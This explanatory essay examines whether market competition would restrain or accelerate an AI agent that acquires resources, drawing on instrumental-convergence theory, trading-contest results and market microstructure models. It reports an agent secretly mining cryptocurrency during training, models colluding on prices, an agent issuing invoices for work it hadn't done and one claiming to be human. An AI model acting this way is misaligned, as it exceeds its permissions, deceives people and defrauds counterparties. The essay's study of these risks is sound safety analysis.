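# Would market competition check or amplify an AI that pursues resources?

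## What it would mean for a market to check an AI

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and trade securities. Agents can already set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Resource acquisition means gathering money, computing power, energy or other assets because they help with almost any goal. AI risk researchers have argued since the 2000s that a capable agent might acquire resources even if nobody asked it to.

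An AI that pursues resources would have to compete with people and other programs already in the economy. To get richer, it would have to find sellers, outbid or outguess rivals, pay brokers, and follow or evade the rules of exchanges and regulators. Competition normally keeps a firm from earning much more than its costs. It might limit an AI in the same way, or it might speed the AI's gains. Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where automated traders have competed for decades.

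### Why an AI might seek resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to gather wealth even though its goal doesn't mention wealth, and to gather it early, since it can use early gains for longer and keep them from others. Its goal also doesn't rule out robbing a bank. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation and theft as ways of getting what others hold. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics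 of artificial super intelligence*, models that choice and finds that rivalry between AIs can lead them to take less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. If its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could go on using resources to verify that it had really made 32, as long as acquiring them had no downside and it had no better use for its time.

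Acquiring things in a market has a cost, and Bostrom concedes that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar limit formally. If one option lets an agent bring about everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the first, but many pairs of options cannot be ranked this way. The thesis that AI agents will pursue power predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and rather little in a world of many powers, where no agent can hope for that and trying is dangerous. So the argument that AI will be acquisitive is weakest under the conditions that a working market is supposed to supply, but it is unsettled whether those conditions would last.

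The main doubt about the argument is whether agents will pursue resources just because resources are useful. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. A person with plenty of uses for money may still refuse to rob a bank because they also care about other people and the law. In the best-known formal result, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal under most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes. They only conjectured that agents will go on to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, whose choices surely affect what the agents end up pursuing.

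The doubt matters less for a trading agent than for predictions of catastrophe. The agent's owner built it to pursue money, so predicting that it will do so requires no theorem. Thorstad's objection still applies to how far the agent would go and what it would do with the proceeds.

### Earning for an owner, or accumulating for itself

An agent that earns for its owner hands over the profit or keeps it invested on the owner's instructions, while one that pursues its own aims accumulates profit for purposes the owner never chose.

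An AI agent has already acquired resources without being asked to, on a small scale. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training an agent named ROME when the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, then matched the firewall's timestamps against the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, although no prompt mentioned either. The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of training, but that is an interpretation, because the logs can establish that the agent started the mining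 but not what purpose, if any, the mining served. The firewall exposed the activity, and the researchers then tightened the restrictions on the model, Axios reported. Competition played no part in checking the agent, since a cryptocurrency network pays for valid computation regardless of who supplies it or why.

In a stock market, an agent's order to buy 500 shares at $40 each specifies only a direction, a quantity and a price. The seller receives $40 a share whether any profit later goes to a pension fund or to more processors for the agent, and rivals can respond only to the trades they see. Any pressure from prices therefore applies equally to an agent that seeks resources for itself and one that doesn't.

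The difference is who controls the money, which is a matter outside the market. An owner can withdraw profits, limit the account or switch the agent off. An agent with its own aims would have reason to reinvest everything and make withdrawal difficult. Brokers who check a customer's identity, or regulators who check who is responsible for the trades, may catch some of this. But those are legal controls, and they would be needed however strong the competition was.

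### Two expectations about competition

Under ordinary economics, competition limits what a trading agent can gain. If an agent discovers that certain shares are underpriced, its own buying raises their price and shrinks the remaining profit. Other traders notice the pattern, or find it independently, and buy too, until the profit per trade falls to roughly the cost of finding the next such opportunity. An agent that misjudges the shares loses money to traders who judged them better. Quillette's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, extends this reasoning to AI in general. The future Hanson considers most likely looks like "lawful capitalism": many organisations supply many AIs, law and competition push suppliers to make them behave as customers want, and the best AI in each area has many competitors of similar ability. Hanson allows that firms will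 sometimes cheat customers or pollute, but rarely.

Others expect nearly the reverse, because an agent that earns more than its rivals can pay for better data and more computing power, and so enter the next contest further ahead. Rivals who cannot beat its design copy it. Owners who insist on approving each step lose business to owners who don't, so they stop insisting. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competitive pressure among corporations and militaries will give rise to agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He reasons, on Darwinian grounds, that selfish systems typically have an advantage over altruistic ones where systems vary and compete.

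One mechanism fits both accounts. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) points out that rivals have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. For example, if an agent will pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, a rival can repeat the cycle indefinitely and collect each time. This strips the foolish agent of its resources, as the economist would hope, but it also leaves a population of agents that are harder to exploit, whatever their aims.

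Argument alone won't settle the disagreement, because much of it depends on whether rivals erode an advantage faster than its holder can reinvest the gains. It also depends on whether the rivals act independently of one another. Both sides could be right, because competition might hold every agent's profit close to its costs and, in the same market, drive every owner to stop supervising its agent.

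### Three senses of "check" and three of "amplify"

Competition checks an agent if it caps the agent's earnings, removes the agent when it errs (as when a losing trader runs out of money), or limits the harm the agent does to others. Competition can do one of these without the others. If a program sells wildly for half an hour and bankrupts its owner, competition removes the program but doesn't protect the investors who sold in a panic alongside it. An agent might also earn very little for years and harm nobody, without competition coming close to removing it.

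Competition amplifies an agent if it increases the winner's gains, pushes owners to grant more autonomy, or spreads errors. Errors spread most directly through copying. When many owners adopt the most profitable design, they also adopt its blind spots, so a misleading signal that would have fooled one trader makes them all sell at once. Errors can also spread through prices, since one agent's mistaken selling lowers the value of what everyone else holds.

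### What happens to an order

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders are ready to buy or sell a share and how many shares they will trade at each price. If the highest offer to buy is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01, the 2-cent gap is called the spread. On a $100 share, that is 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and who earns the spread, the gap between the two prices. Market makers can lose money to customers who know more than they do. If a customer buys a share at $100.01 just before good news raises its value, the market maker has sold it for too little. Market makers protect themselves by widening the spread, or by moving both prices, when orders seem to come from well-informed traders.

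Now suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at once. The book holds 300 shares for sale at $100.01, 400 at $100.02 and 300 at $100.04. The agent buys them all at an average of $100.023, which is 2.3 cents above the midpoint, and the cheapest shares still on offer cost more than $100.04. When a trader's own orders move the price against the trader, the movement is called price impact. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, so price impact is small where liquidity is high. Larger orders have more impact but are based on no better information. Every strategy therefore has a capacity, which is the amount of money it can use before price impact cancels its advantage.

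Leverage is the use of borrowed money to invest. A trader who adds $40 million of loans to $10 million of capital can hold $50 million of shares. A 2% rise in the shares then earns $1 million before interest, or 10% of the capital, while a 20% fall wipes out the capital. Lenders usually demand more collateral or sell the shares themselves before losses reach that point, often when prices are already falling.

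Rent is profit above what a competitor needs to stay in the market. If data, staff, machines and an ordinary return on capital cost a trading firm $8 million a year, and the firm takes in $11 million, its rent is $3 million. Competition caps an agent's earnings when rivals drive its rent towards zero. The agent may still survive comfortably, but it can then grow only from the ordinary return on its capital.

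### Why finance, and where it may mislead

No other market has let software act with so little human approval for as long as financial markets have. Exchanges record the time of each trade to a small fraction of a second, results are measured in dollars, and regulators investigate serious accidents and publish their findings. Researchers can therefore test claims about competition between automated agents against data from these markets.

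Competition works differently outside finance. A rival who learns of a trading idea can copy it quickly because it needs no factory, whereas a rival to a good manufacturer may need years to build a plant. Competitors would therefore probably erode an advantage in goods more slowly than evidence from finance suggests. A trader who beats the market average also gains at the expense of other traders, while a manufacturer can profit and leave its customers better off. In labour markets, where an agent would sell its work, buyers often cannot judge quality in advance, so they rely partly on reputation where traders on an exchange would rely on price.

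Computing power is probably the hardest case. Few firms make the most advanced chips, supply takes a long time to expand, and a processor, unlike a share, can make the agent that controls it more capable, so a purchase can increase the advantage that earned the money for it. If competition failed to restrain an agent in large, crowded stock markets, expecting it to do better in the market for chips would be optimistic. If it succeeded in stock markets, that would be only moderately reassuring about chips. Evidence from stock markets may, however, overstate the danger of errors, since mistakes in few other markets can spread within seconds and on borrowed money.

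### An example agent

Suppose an agent, called the example agent here, starts with $10 million and trades 500 US stocks. In each stock, $1 billion of shares changes hands every day, and the daily volatility (the standard deviation of the daily price change) is 2%. An agent's edge is the average profit per dollar traded that it earns from better information, speed or judgement, before costs such as price impact. The example agent's edge averages 20 basis points a day. It faces the same prices whether it works for its owner or for itself.

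An edge of 20 basis points is a tenth of a stock's daily volatility, so if price changes follow a bell curve, the agent makes money on any one stock on about 54% of days. Across 500 stocks, many of the errors cancel, but stocks tend to rise and fall together, which limits the effect. If the agent invests all its money once a day, it earns $20,000 on an average day. If it could reinvest at the same rate for a year of 252 trading days, its money would grow by a factor of 1.002 to the power of 252, or about 1.65, which would be an extraordinary gain of 65% before costs.

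At the start, almost nothing limits its growth. An even split puts $20,000 into each stock, or 0.002% of that stock's daily volume, which is far too little to move the price noticeably. With $10 billion, the same split would put $20 million into each stock, or 2% of daily volume, and price impact would begin to limit growth.

The effect of competition on this agent depends first on whether such an edge is realistic, given what AI agents have earned so far. If it is, the effect also depends on how quickly rivals would remove the edge once they had the same information, and on how far the agent could compound any profit that survived. Some advantages consist only in being first, by thousandths or millionths of a second, and there the fastest trader might take all the profit with a tiny lead. All of this assumes that the rivals compete. They might instead collude tacitly, keeping profits above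 the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

If the agent made a serious mistake, how much would it lose, and how much would others lose, before anyone stepped in? Could a circuit breaker, which halts or limits trading when prices move more than a set amount, stop the damage? Could a kill switch, which cancels a trader's orders and blocks new ones? If the agent grew strong enough to take resources, when would it still trade for them? How much freedom would its owner give it, knowing that competitors had already given their agents more?

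## Measuring the advantage: what AI agents have earned so far

The example agent earns 20 basis points a day on the money it invests, before costs. Profits alone don't reliably show whether a real agent does as well, because a trader with no edge makes money in about half of all weeks and one with a good edge loses money in many. Researchers have therefore tested programs either on decades of past prices, which gives a long record of simulated trades, or with a live account, which gives real trades but only a short record.

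### Thirty years of past prices

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh (2025), researchers at Stanford and Boston College, built what they call an AI analyst to estimate how much it could have added to the returns of about 3,300 actively managed US stock funds between 1990 and 2020. They first trained it on market data from 1980 to 1990 to relate 170 variables to later stock returns, according to Walsh's *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (2025). The variables all came from public sources and ranged from Treasury rates to the tone of companies' earnings calls. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) describes the program as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and is not a language model. The researchers retrained it every year on a growing stretch of data.

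Each quarter the program sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it then replaced the likely losers in a fund's portfolio with similar stocks that had better prospects, keeping the fund's level of risk and number of stocks the same. At the end of the quarter the researchers recorded the gain and reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The program's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it beat 93% of the managers. DeHaan told Walsh that the team spent a year looking for a mistake without finding one.

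For a fund of $1 billion (a size assumed here for illustration), $17.1 million is 1.7% a quarter, or slightly less than 3 basis points per trading day, about a seventh of what the example agent earns. The program changed roughly half of each portfolio, so the money it moved gained about 3.4%, but it could do this only once a quarter.

Even 3 basis points a day may overstate the program's advantage. Walsh points out that the experiment in effect sent an AI analyst back in time and gave it to a single team. Noh cautions that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool. The statistician Leo Breiman published the random forest in its standard form in 2001, so for the first third of the test the program used a method that no fund manager could have bought. The researchers also interpret the $17.1 million as a sign of how expensive it was to extract useful information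 from public data, so the figure is a gain before those costs are subtracted. Finally, because the trades were simulated, they could not affect past prices, and a researcher can only subtract an estimate of the price impact they would have had.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues' *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine* also found that a program beat most human analysts at forecasting stock prices and that its lead later shrank.

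Language models are also hard to test on past market data because their training text describes what happened. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on accounts of that month's crash. Finance researchers call this lookahead bias. It is easy to avoid with a random forest, since the researcher decides exactly which years of data to include, but very hard to avoid with a model whose training text covers most of the internet. ThinkAdvisor (2026) explains that this is why people have started giving language models accounts in live markets.

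### Live trading contests

The best known of these contests is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season as a test of whether a language model with minimal guidance could trade systematically from numerical data. On 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts track the price of a coin and never expire. All six models received the same prompt and market data, none had access to news, and no human could intervene. They could borrow up to 20 times their capital, and at that limit a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out an account.

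The season lasted 17 days. The table shows the returns from Sina's Chinese review of the contest, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), next to the closing balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return (Sina) | Closing balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
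| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

Sina and ForkLog give different figures for the four losers, possibly because they took them at different times. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* supports Sina's figure for GPT-5. The difference is small for the group as a whole, which lost 28% of its $60,000 by Sina's figures and just under 30% by ForkLog's.

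Nof1 ran a follow-up, Season 1.5, for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares under four sets of rules: a baseline, a version with strict limits on losses, one in which each model could see its rivals' balances, and one with high leverage. Of the 32 accounts, which started with $10,000 each, six finished in profit, and their combined value fell by about a third. Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% when it could see its rivals' balances, but it gained only 12.1% across its four accounts. Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 under one of the new prompts. Sina also reports that small changes in a prompt's wording greatly changed how often the models traded and how much they bet, so a result may reflect the prompt as much as the model. A planned second season had not begun by 27 November 2026.

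A University of Hong Kong trial had ten newer models trade on live data, mainly in currencies, for six weeks from April 2026. Each started with $100,000, which may have been simulated money. Results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). DeepSeek had been one of the two winners in the first Alpha Arena. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and ended near break-even, while Claude Opus 4.6 made more than 1,000 trades and lost a substantial amount.

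### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

The standard test of skill starts from the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average annual return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its annual returns. A fund that beats cash by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

An average taken over only a few years is itself uncertain. If the annual standard deviation is σ, the average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The t-statistic divides the average return by that standard error, so for a Sharpe ratio S it is approximately

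t = S × √T

Researchers commonly treat a t-statistic of 2 as the minimum evidence of skill, and a trader with no edge reaches it only about 2% of the time. Reaching it takes four years with a Sharpe ratio of 1, one year with a ratio of 2, and sixteen years with a ratio of 0.5.

A trader's expected t-statistic is their annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years traded. Two weeks is 0.038 of a year, so a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would finish a two-week contest with an expected t-statistic of about 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reaching 2 in that time would require a Sharpe ratio above 10. Reaching it in six weeks, the length of the Hong Kong trial, would require a ratio of nearly 6.

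Measuring the account every hour instead of every day doesn't help, because the Sharpe ratio for each period falls by the same factor as the square root of the number of periods rises. Leverage doesn't help either, since it multiplies the average return and the standard deviation equally. Making more independent bets does help, because their errors partly cancel, which raises the Sharpe ratio.

That last point favours the example agent, which holds 500 stocks. If their returns were independent, its edge would be detectable within a day, but stocks move together. If these common movements keep the whole portfolio's daily volatility at 1%, the agent's edge of 20 basis points a day is a fifth of that volatility, equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.2. Its expected t-statistic would then reach 2 after 100 trading days, but would be only 0.63 after the ten trading days of a two-week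 contest. The agent would lose money in about one such contest in four. So Alpha Arena could easily have missed an agent with an edge large enough to earn 65% a year.

The formula assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and that their spread stays about the same. A strategy that makes small gains for years and then suffers one enormous loss will have an excellent Sharpe ratio until that loss.

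### Counting the losers and the costs

Picking the best result in a contest also favors lucky entrants. If 32 traders with no skill made independent bets, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one would reach a t-statistic of 2. Grok 4.20's 34.6% was the best of 32 results, so it is almost no evidence of Grok's skill. The typical result is more informative. ThinkAdvisor reported that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 public trading contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

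Bad luck could explain the losses, because all 32 accounts in Season 1.5 traded the same few technology stocks over the same fortnight, and one bad week could have caused most of the losses. If each account had instead had an independent, even chance of profit, six or fewer would have made money in only about one contest in 3,700.

Trading costs are a more likely cause of at least part of the loss. If each trade were for $10,000 and cost 2 basis points in fees and spread, or $2, Qwen's 1,418 trades would cost $2,836 in two weeks, or 28% of its starting capital. Grok's 158 trades would cost $316. Both figures depend on the assumed trade size and fee, but a model that trades nine times as often needs nine times the gross profit to cover its costs, whatever the fee is. Gemini made 238 trades in the first season, and Sina attributes some of Gemini's decline to fees and to worse prices than Gemini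 aimed for.

Public results can also leave out agents that succeed. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he tracks had shown a lasting edge, according to ThinkAdvisor. He also expects that anyone whose agent starts to work will keep quiet about it. Publicised results therefore overrepresent lucky winners and experiments that failed in entertaining ways.

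The most impressive-sounding evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying*, an opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives, reports that bots hold 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. If both numbers are right, bots are over-represented at the top, since an equal chance for every wallet would put about six in the top 20. This suggests that some automated traders there have an edge. The average bot's earnings are still unknown, because a ranking by total profit leaves out the bots that lost money and favours accounts with more capital, whatever their return on each dollar. A "bot" also need not be a language model choosing its own trades, since a simple program that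 buys whenever two related contracts are mispriced would count too. The article gives no dollar earnings, either for these bots or for the trading platform that its author, a hydrologist, built with an AI coding tool.

### Shops and start-ups

An agent that pursues resources could sell things instead of trading securities, and several groups have tried to measure how well it would do.

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put a version of the Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic chose a shop because running one is a simple early test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources. The agent lost money. Anthropic later recounted that employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Futurism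 reported that a similar agent in a newspaper's offices spent its $1,000 on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ruined the business.

In Project Vend's second phase, the shop became profitable with newer models and better tools, The Decoder reported, although people could still manipulate the agent. By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that humans probably couldn't do much better, but his company builds these systems and so has a stake in that view. The shop also has an easy market because its customers are already in the building.

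Simulation results have improved quickly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has a year to make as much money as possible while some suppliers try to cheat it and some customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, and the best score has risen by about $822 for each month of model releases. (In a version with competing machines, some models tried to fix prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).)

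It would be a mistake to extrapolate the 31-fold gain from $500 to $15,515, because one vending machine can sell only so many drinks. The profit comes to about $41 a day, and investing another $15,000 in the same machine would add almost nothing to it. The balance also excludes the cost of running the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in a simulated year. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $1,500 to $2,500.

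Starting a real business from nothing has been much harder. The research group Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the group's report, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, puts the loss at $447. The group then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. The agents spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on computing, so computing made up nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

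Andon Labs has since tested much stronger models. From 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 lost money, from $18 to $503 each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) puts the average loss per business, before computing costs, at $89 for Astra, $203 for Fable and $256 for Neon. Astra sold nothing but lost the least because it spent the least. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $698, but spent more than that, largely on advertising. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans.

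Three days is too short to judge a business, since most human founders would also have lost money by then. Still, the losses have a plausible common cause. Fable could make things people would pay for, such as funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but it spent too much on finding customers, whereas the office shop never had to find any.

### How large an edge the evidence allows

The public record doesn't support a positive edge after costs for a language model trading by itself, but it doesn't rule one out. If daily volatility is 1%, the average daily return over ten days of trading has a standard error of 32 basis points. A contest result of exactly zero would therefore be compatible with a true average anywhere from a loss of 63 basis points a day to a gain of 63. Six weeks of trading would narrow that range to about 37 on either side of zero, which still includes the example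 agent's 20.

The better reason to doubt the example agent's edge of 20 basis points is that it is so large. DeHaan and colleagues' program had decades of data and no rival with the same tool, yet it gained less than 3 basis points a day on the fund size assumed earlier. A realistic edge for an agent trading large US stocks today is therefore probably between zero and a few basis points a day before costs. The example is deliberately generous, and if competition can hold back an agent with an edge of 20 basis points, it can hold back one with an edge of 3.

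Language models lose money in trading in fairly consistent ways. Jay Azhang, who founded Nof1, told Bloomberg that they are good at research and at picking the right tool, but don't know how much weight to give each of the many influences on a share price. They buy at the wrong moment, bet the wrong amount and trade too often. They do better at narrower tasks. In one benchmark, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, although if two-thirds of the estimates moved the same way, always guessing that direction would have scored about as well. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, which has private research and gets better prices on its trades.

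## How quickly rivals remove an information advantage

An agent that knows more than others about what a share is worth can profit until the price reflects that knowledge. The agent's own orders push the price towards the right value, and so do the orders of rivals with the same information. A standard economic model separates these two effects and gives the dollar amount the agent loses to each extra rival.

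### One trader who knows the value

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market with three kinds of traders. An insider knows what a share will be worth. Uninformed traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and trade with everyone else.

In each round of trading, the insider and the uninformed traders first send in their orders simultaneously. The market makers then see the total, but not who ordered what, and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total. Heavy net buying might reflect good news or chance, so they raise the price only part of the way. They break even on average, so the insider's profit comes from the uninformed traders.

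Let σv be the standard deviation of the share's value around its starting price. Let σu be the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net order, which measures how much uninformed trading there is. Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. If the insider knows that the share is worth d dollars more than the starting price, an order for x shares earns on average

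x × (d − λx)

because the order itself raises the price by λx. The best order is x = d/(2λ), which closes half the gap between price and value. The market makers expect the insider to trade this way, and they break even when λ is σv/(2σu). Averaged over all the values the share might have, the insider's profit is

σv × σu / 2

If σv is $2 and σu is 100,000 shares, λ is $0.00001, so an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by one cent. When the share is worth $2 more than its price, the insider buys 100,000 shares, which pushes the price up by $1 and leaves a profit of $1 on each share. The total profit is $100,000, which is also the insider's average profit over all possible share values.

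Only its own price impact restrains the insider in this market. If uninformed trading doubles, the insider can double its orders without moving the price any further, and its profit doubles too. When Kyle allows many rounds of trading, the insider spreads its orders over the day. The price gradually reflects the insider's information and is accurate by the end of the day, when the insider has finished trading. With continuous trading, the insider's expected profit rises to σv × σu, or $200,000.

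The model may understate what a sole holder could earn at first. In the model, market makers know how well informed the insider is likely to be, and they set λ accordingly. If an AI were much better informed than market makers expected, its orders would move prices too little until they learned from their losses.

### Several traders who know the same thing

Now suppose that N traders all know d. Each keeps buying until the remaining gap between value and price equals the cost of pushing up the price of its own shares. None of them counts the cost to the others, so together they buy more than a sole insider would. If each buys x shares, this condition is d − λNx = λx, which gives x = d/(λ(N + 1)). Their combined orders therefore close N/(N + 1) of the gap. Once the market makers have adjusted λ so that they break even, the traders' joint expected profit is

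σv × σu × √N / (N + 1)

With the same $2 and 100,000 shares, the results are as follows.

| Traders who know the value | Profit for each | Joint profit | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $47,100 | $94,300 | 67% |
| 3 | $28,900 | $86,600 | 75% |
| 10 | $5,750 | $57,500 | 91% |
| 100 | $198 | $19,800 | 99% |

A single rival cuts the first trader's profit by more than half, and nine rivals cut it by 94%. The strength of this check therefore depends almost entirely on how many others know the same thing. Competition here can limit each agent's earnings long before it does much for the uninformed traders, whose losses equal the informed traders' joint profit. That joint profit falls by only 6% when a second informed trader arrives, and it is still more than half its original size when there are ten.

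N is the number of independent decision-makers, not the number of copies of a program. If one owner ran ten copies of an agent and coordinated their orders, the copies would trade like a single insider and earn $100,000 in total. Agents with separate owners would do the same if they learned to collude.

Rivalry has a much larger effect when trading is continuous. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several traders who share the same lasting information and have many rounds in which to use it. They no longer gain by waiting, because any profit one trader leaves for later will be taken by another now. As the rounds get closer together, the traders reveal their information almost at once. Very few uninformed orders arrive in that time, so the traders have hardly anyone to profit from. Adding a second informed trader therefore reduces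 an expected profit of $200,000 to almost nothing.

That result holds only if the rivals have exactly the same information. If each knows something different, a large order reveals part of a trader's information to a rival, who can combine it with their own. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, explains that such traders may each hold back, hoping the other will reveal more first. Prices then absorb information more slowly, and later they can be less accurate than if one trader had held all of it. So two funds that run the same AI on different data would restrain each other less than two that also use the same data.

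Uncertainty weakens the effect too. In *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (2025), Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev studied informed traders who don't know how much uninformed trading to expect. As this uncertainty grows, the traders become more cautious and earn less, but competitors cut back less sharply than a coordinated group would. When the uncertainty is large enough, competitors earn more than the group.

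The example agent starts with $20,000 in each stock, which is too little to move the price, so it earns whatever gap its larger rivals leave. Suppose its edge of 20 basis points is the gap before anyone else acts on the information. One large rival with the same information would halve the gap to 10 basis points. Ten such rivals would reduce it to 1.8, cutting the agent's daily profit on $10 million from $20,000 to about $1,800. A 2-basis-point spread would then turn that profit into a loss.

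### Why some profit has to remain

Rivals cannot drive the profit from information to zero if information costs money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explain in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could recover the cost of finding it out. People would stop looking, and prices would no longer reflect that information. A market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong by enough that the profit from trading on the errors covers the cost of the research that finds them.

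In the earlier example, adding a research cost limits the number of rivals. If learning the share's value costs $5,000, eleven traders can do so profitably. Each earns about $5,025 and keeps $25 after paying for the research, while a twelfth would push everyone's earnings down to about $4,440. If the research costs $50,000, only one trader enters and keeps $50,000 after paying for it, because two would earn $47,100 each and lose money. The tenfold increase in cost therefore raises the rent, which is the profit left after paying for research, from almost nothing to half the trader's gross profit.

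AI lowers the cost of some research, which should bring in more rivals, but it also makes it easier to learn from other people's research. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), a conference panel transcript, finance professor Thierry Foucault warned that trading firms use AI to extract information from market data. Those data are informative only because other people did the original research and traded on it. If the firms take much of the profit from that research, fewer people will do it, and prices could become less accurate even as more firms compete to analyze them with AI.

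### How fast real advantages have faded

The best long-run evidence comes from patterns that academics have published. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict which stocks would outperform others. For each variable, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.) They then compared each portfolio's returns during the period the original study covered, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

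The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month during the original studies, 0.402% between their end and publication, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each portfolio with its own earlier returns, returns fell 26% below their original level before publication and 58% below it afterward. The decline before publication partly reflects flukes, since researchers who try enough variables will find some that worked by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percentage points as the most that flukes can explain, because some traders probably knew of the findings before they were published. They attribute the other 32 points to traders who learned from the publications. Trading in the relevant stocks also rose after publication, and short sellers increasingly bet against the stocks predicted to do badly.

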